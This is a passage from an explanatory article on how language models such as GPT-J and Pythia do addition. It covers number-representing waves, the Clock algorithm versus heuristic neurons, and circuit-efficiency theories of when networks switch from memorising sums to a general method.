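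Trott measured only which tokens these heads attend to, not how the heads affect the model's predictions, and attending to the previous token is far simpler than adding. Still, his results suggest that researchers looking for GPT-J's mechanism in a larger model should search for parts that do the same job, without expecting them to be in the same layer.

Similar training is another reason to expect the cases to match. Fu and colleagues compare number representations to eyes, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as octopuses. Training on decimal text places similar demands on models, so they tend to develop waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The waves also appear in newer models such as Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. When Fu and colleagues trained a network on sums in base 16, it developed neither the usual waves nor readable remainders. They attribute this to 16, unlike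 10, not being the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor.

A new model trained on ordinary text will therefore probably have these waves, but they provide little evidence about how it adds. Word2vec, an older method that represents words as vectors and can't do sums, also produces them and scores 29 for the last digit. Training on decimal text encourages models to represent last digits, but it does not require them to combine two digits in any particular way.

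Showing that a new model uses the whole mechanism would require a causal test in that model. For the Clock algorithm, researchers would have to find helices for both numbers and their sum, identify the neurons that combine them, and show that changing the input angles changes the sum as predicted. Nobody has shown all of this even in GPT-J. The heuristic account needs an equally careful test, because people chose its categories by looking at plots. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that these categories may reflect human ideas about numbers more than how the model represents them.

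### When a general method displaces memory

So far the comparison has been between trained models, but theories of training also make predictions about when one mechanism should replace another. The most developed is Varma and colleagues' account of why small networks stop relying on memorised sums. It rests on the efficiency of a circuit, which is how high a score it can give the right answer for a given size of weights. Training reduces

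total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Once a network gets all its training pairs right, it can still reduce the prediction error by giving the right answers even higher scores. That takes larger weights, which the second term penalises. Strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other gives the same scores with smaller weights, so training gradually moves the work to the efficient one.

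Only the memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, so the general circuit is more efficient once the dataset exceeds the critical size. The network still memorises first because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition mod 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. They trained others on large sets of correct answers to get networks that relied on the general method, and checked that waves produced more than 95 percent of the scores. With more training data, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but the general ones did not.

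The theory also predicted, less obviously, that stronger weight decay would not change the critical amount of data, because weight decay penalises both circuits. When Varma and colleagues made networks return to memorising by cutting their training data, accuracy on unseen pairs collapsed at about the same amount of data regardless of the strength of weight decay.

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the account to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer networks on the same task and varied the length of the residual stream vector. A network with a length of 64 needed about 3,000 training pairs to solve nearly all the unseen ones, compared with about 4,000 for a length of 32. Larger networks therefore switched to the general method with less data, but they could also memorise more.

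These two effects can work against each other. With plenty of data, larger networks did steadily better on unseen pairs. With less data, accuracy could rise with size, fall as networks became large enough to memorise every training pair, then rise again. A larger network is therefore not always more likely to have a general method.

Adding a second task that required pure memorisation made a much bigger difference. When Huang and colleagues did this, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger before it could solve unseen sums. They suggest that something similar may happen in language models, which have to store many facts while learning general skills. However, they measured the networks' accuracy and did not check which method each one used.

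Varma and colleagues note that when there are few possible inputs, even the complete set may be below the critical amount. Under the theory, language models of any size might therefore continue to recall the 100 sums of two single digits. For longer sums, a general method should have the advantage, and larger models should need fewer examples to learn it.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Qwen2.5's multiplication errors are consistent with larger models relying less on memory. In Pythia, however, the advantage of frequent numbers over rare ones in multiplication grows with model size, the opposite of what a simple version of the theory suggests. The theory may not apply directly to either family, because efficiency is harder to define when no circuit gets all of its training text right.

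Heuristics raise a more basic problem, because Varma and colleagues assume that a network has only two options, a memorising circuit and a general one. A neuron that supports every answer ending in 5 falls between the two, since it helps with many sums but can't solve any of them alone. With many such partial solutions available, a model could improve gradually without a sharp switch. This fits the gradual appearance of heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

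Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may learn simple heuristics early and keep reinforcing them, and they leave open whether stronger regularisation would help. Circuit efficiency gives no clear reason to expect that it would. Memorisation is inefficient because it has to grow with every new example, but a set of heuristics that covers most sums does not have to. Weight decay would favour the Clock algorithm over such a set only if the algorithm produced equally high scores with smaller weights, and nobody has measured this in a language model.
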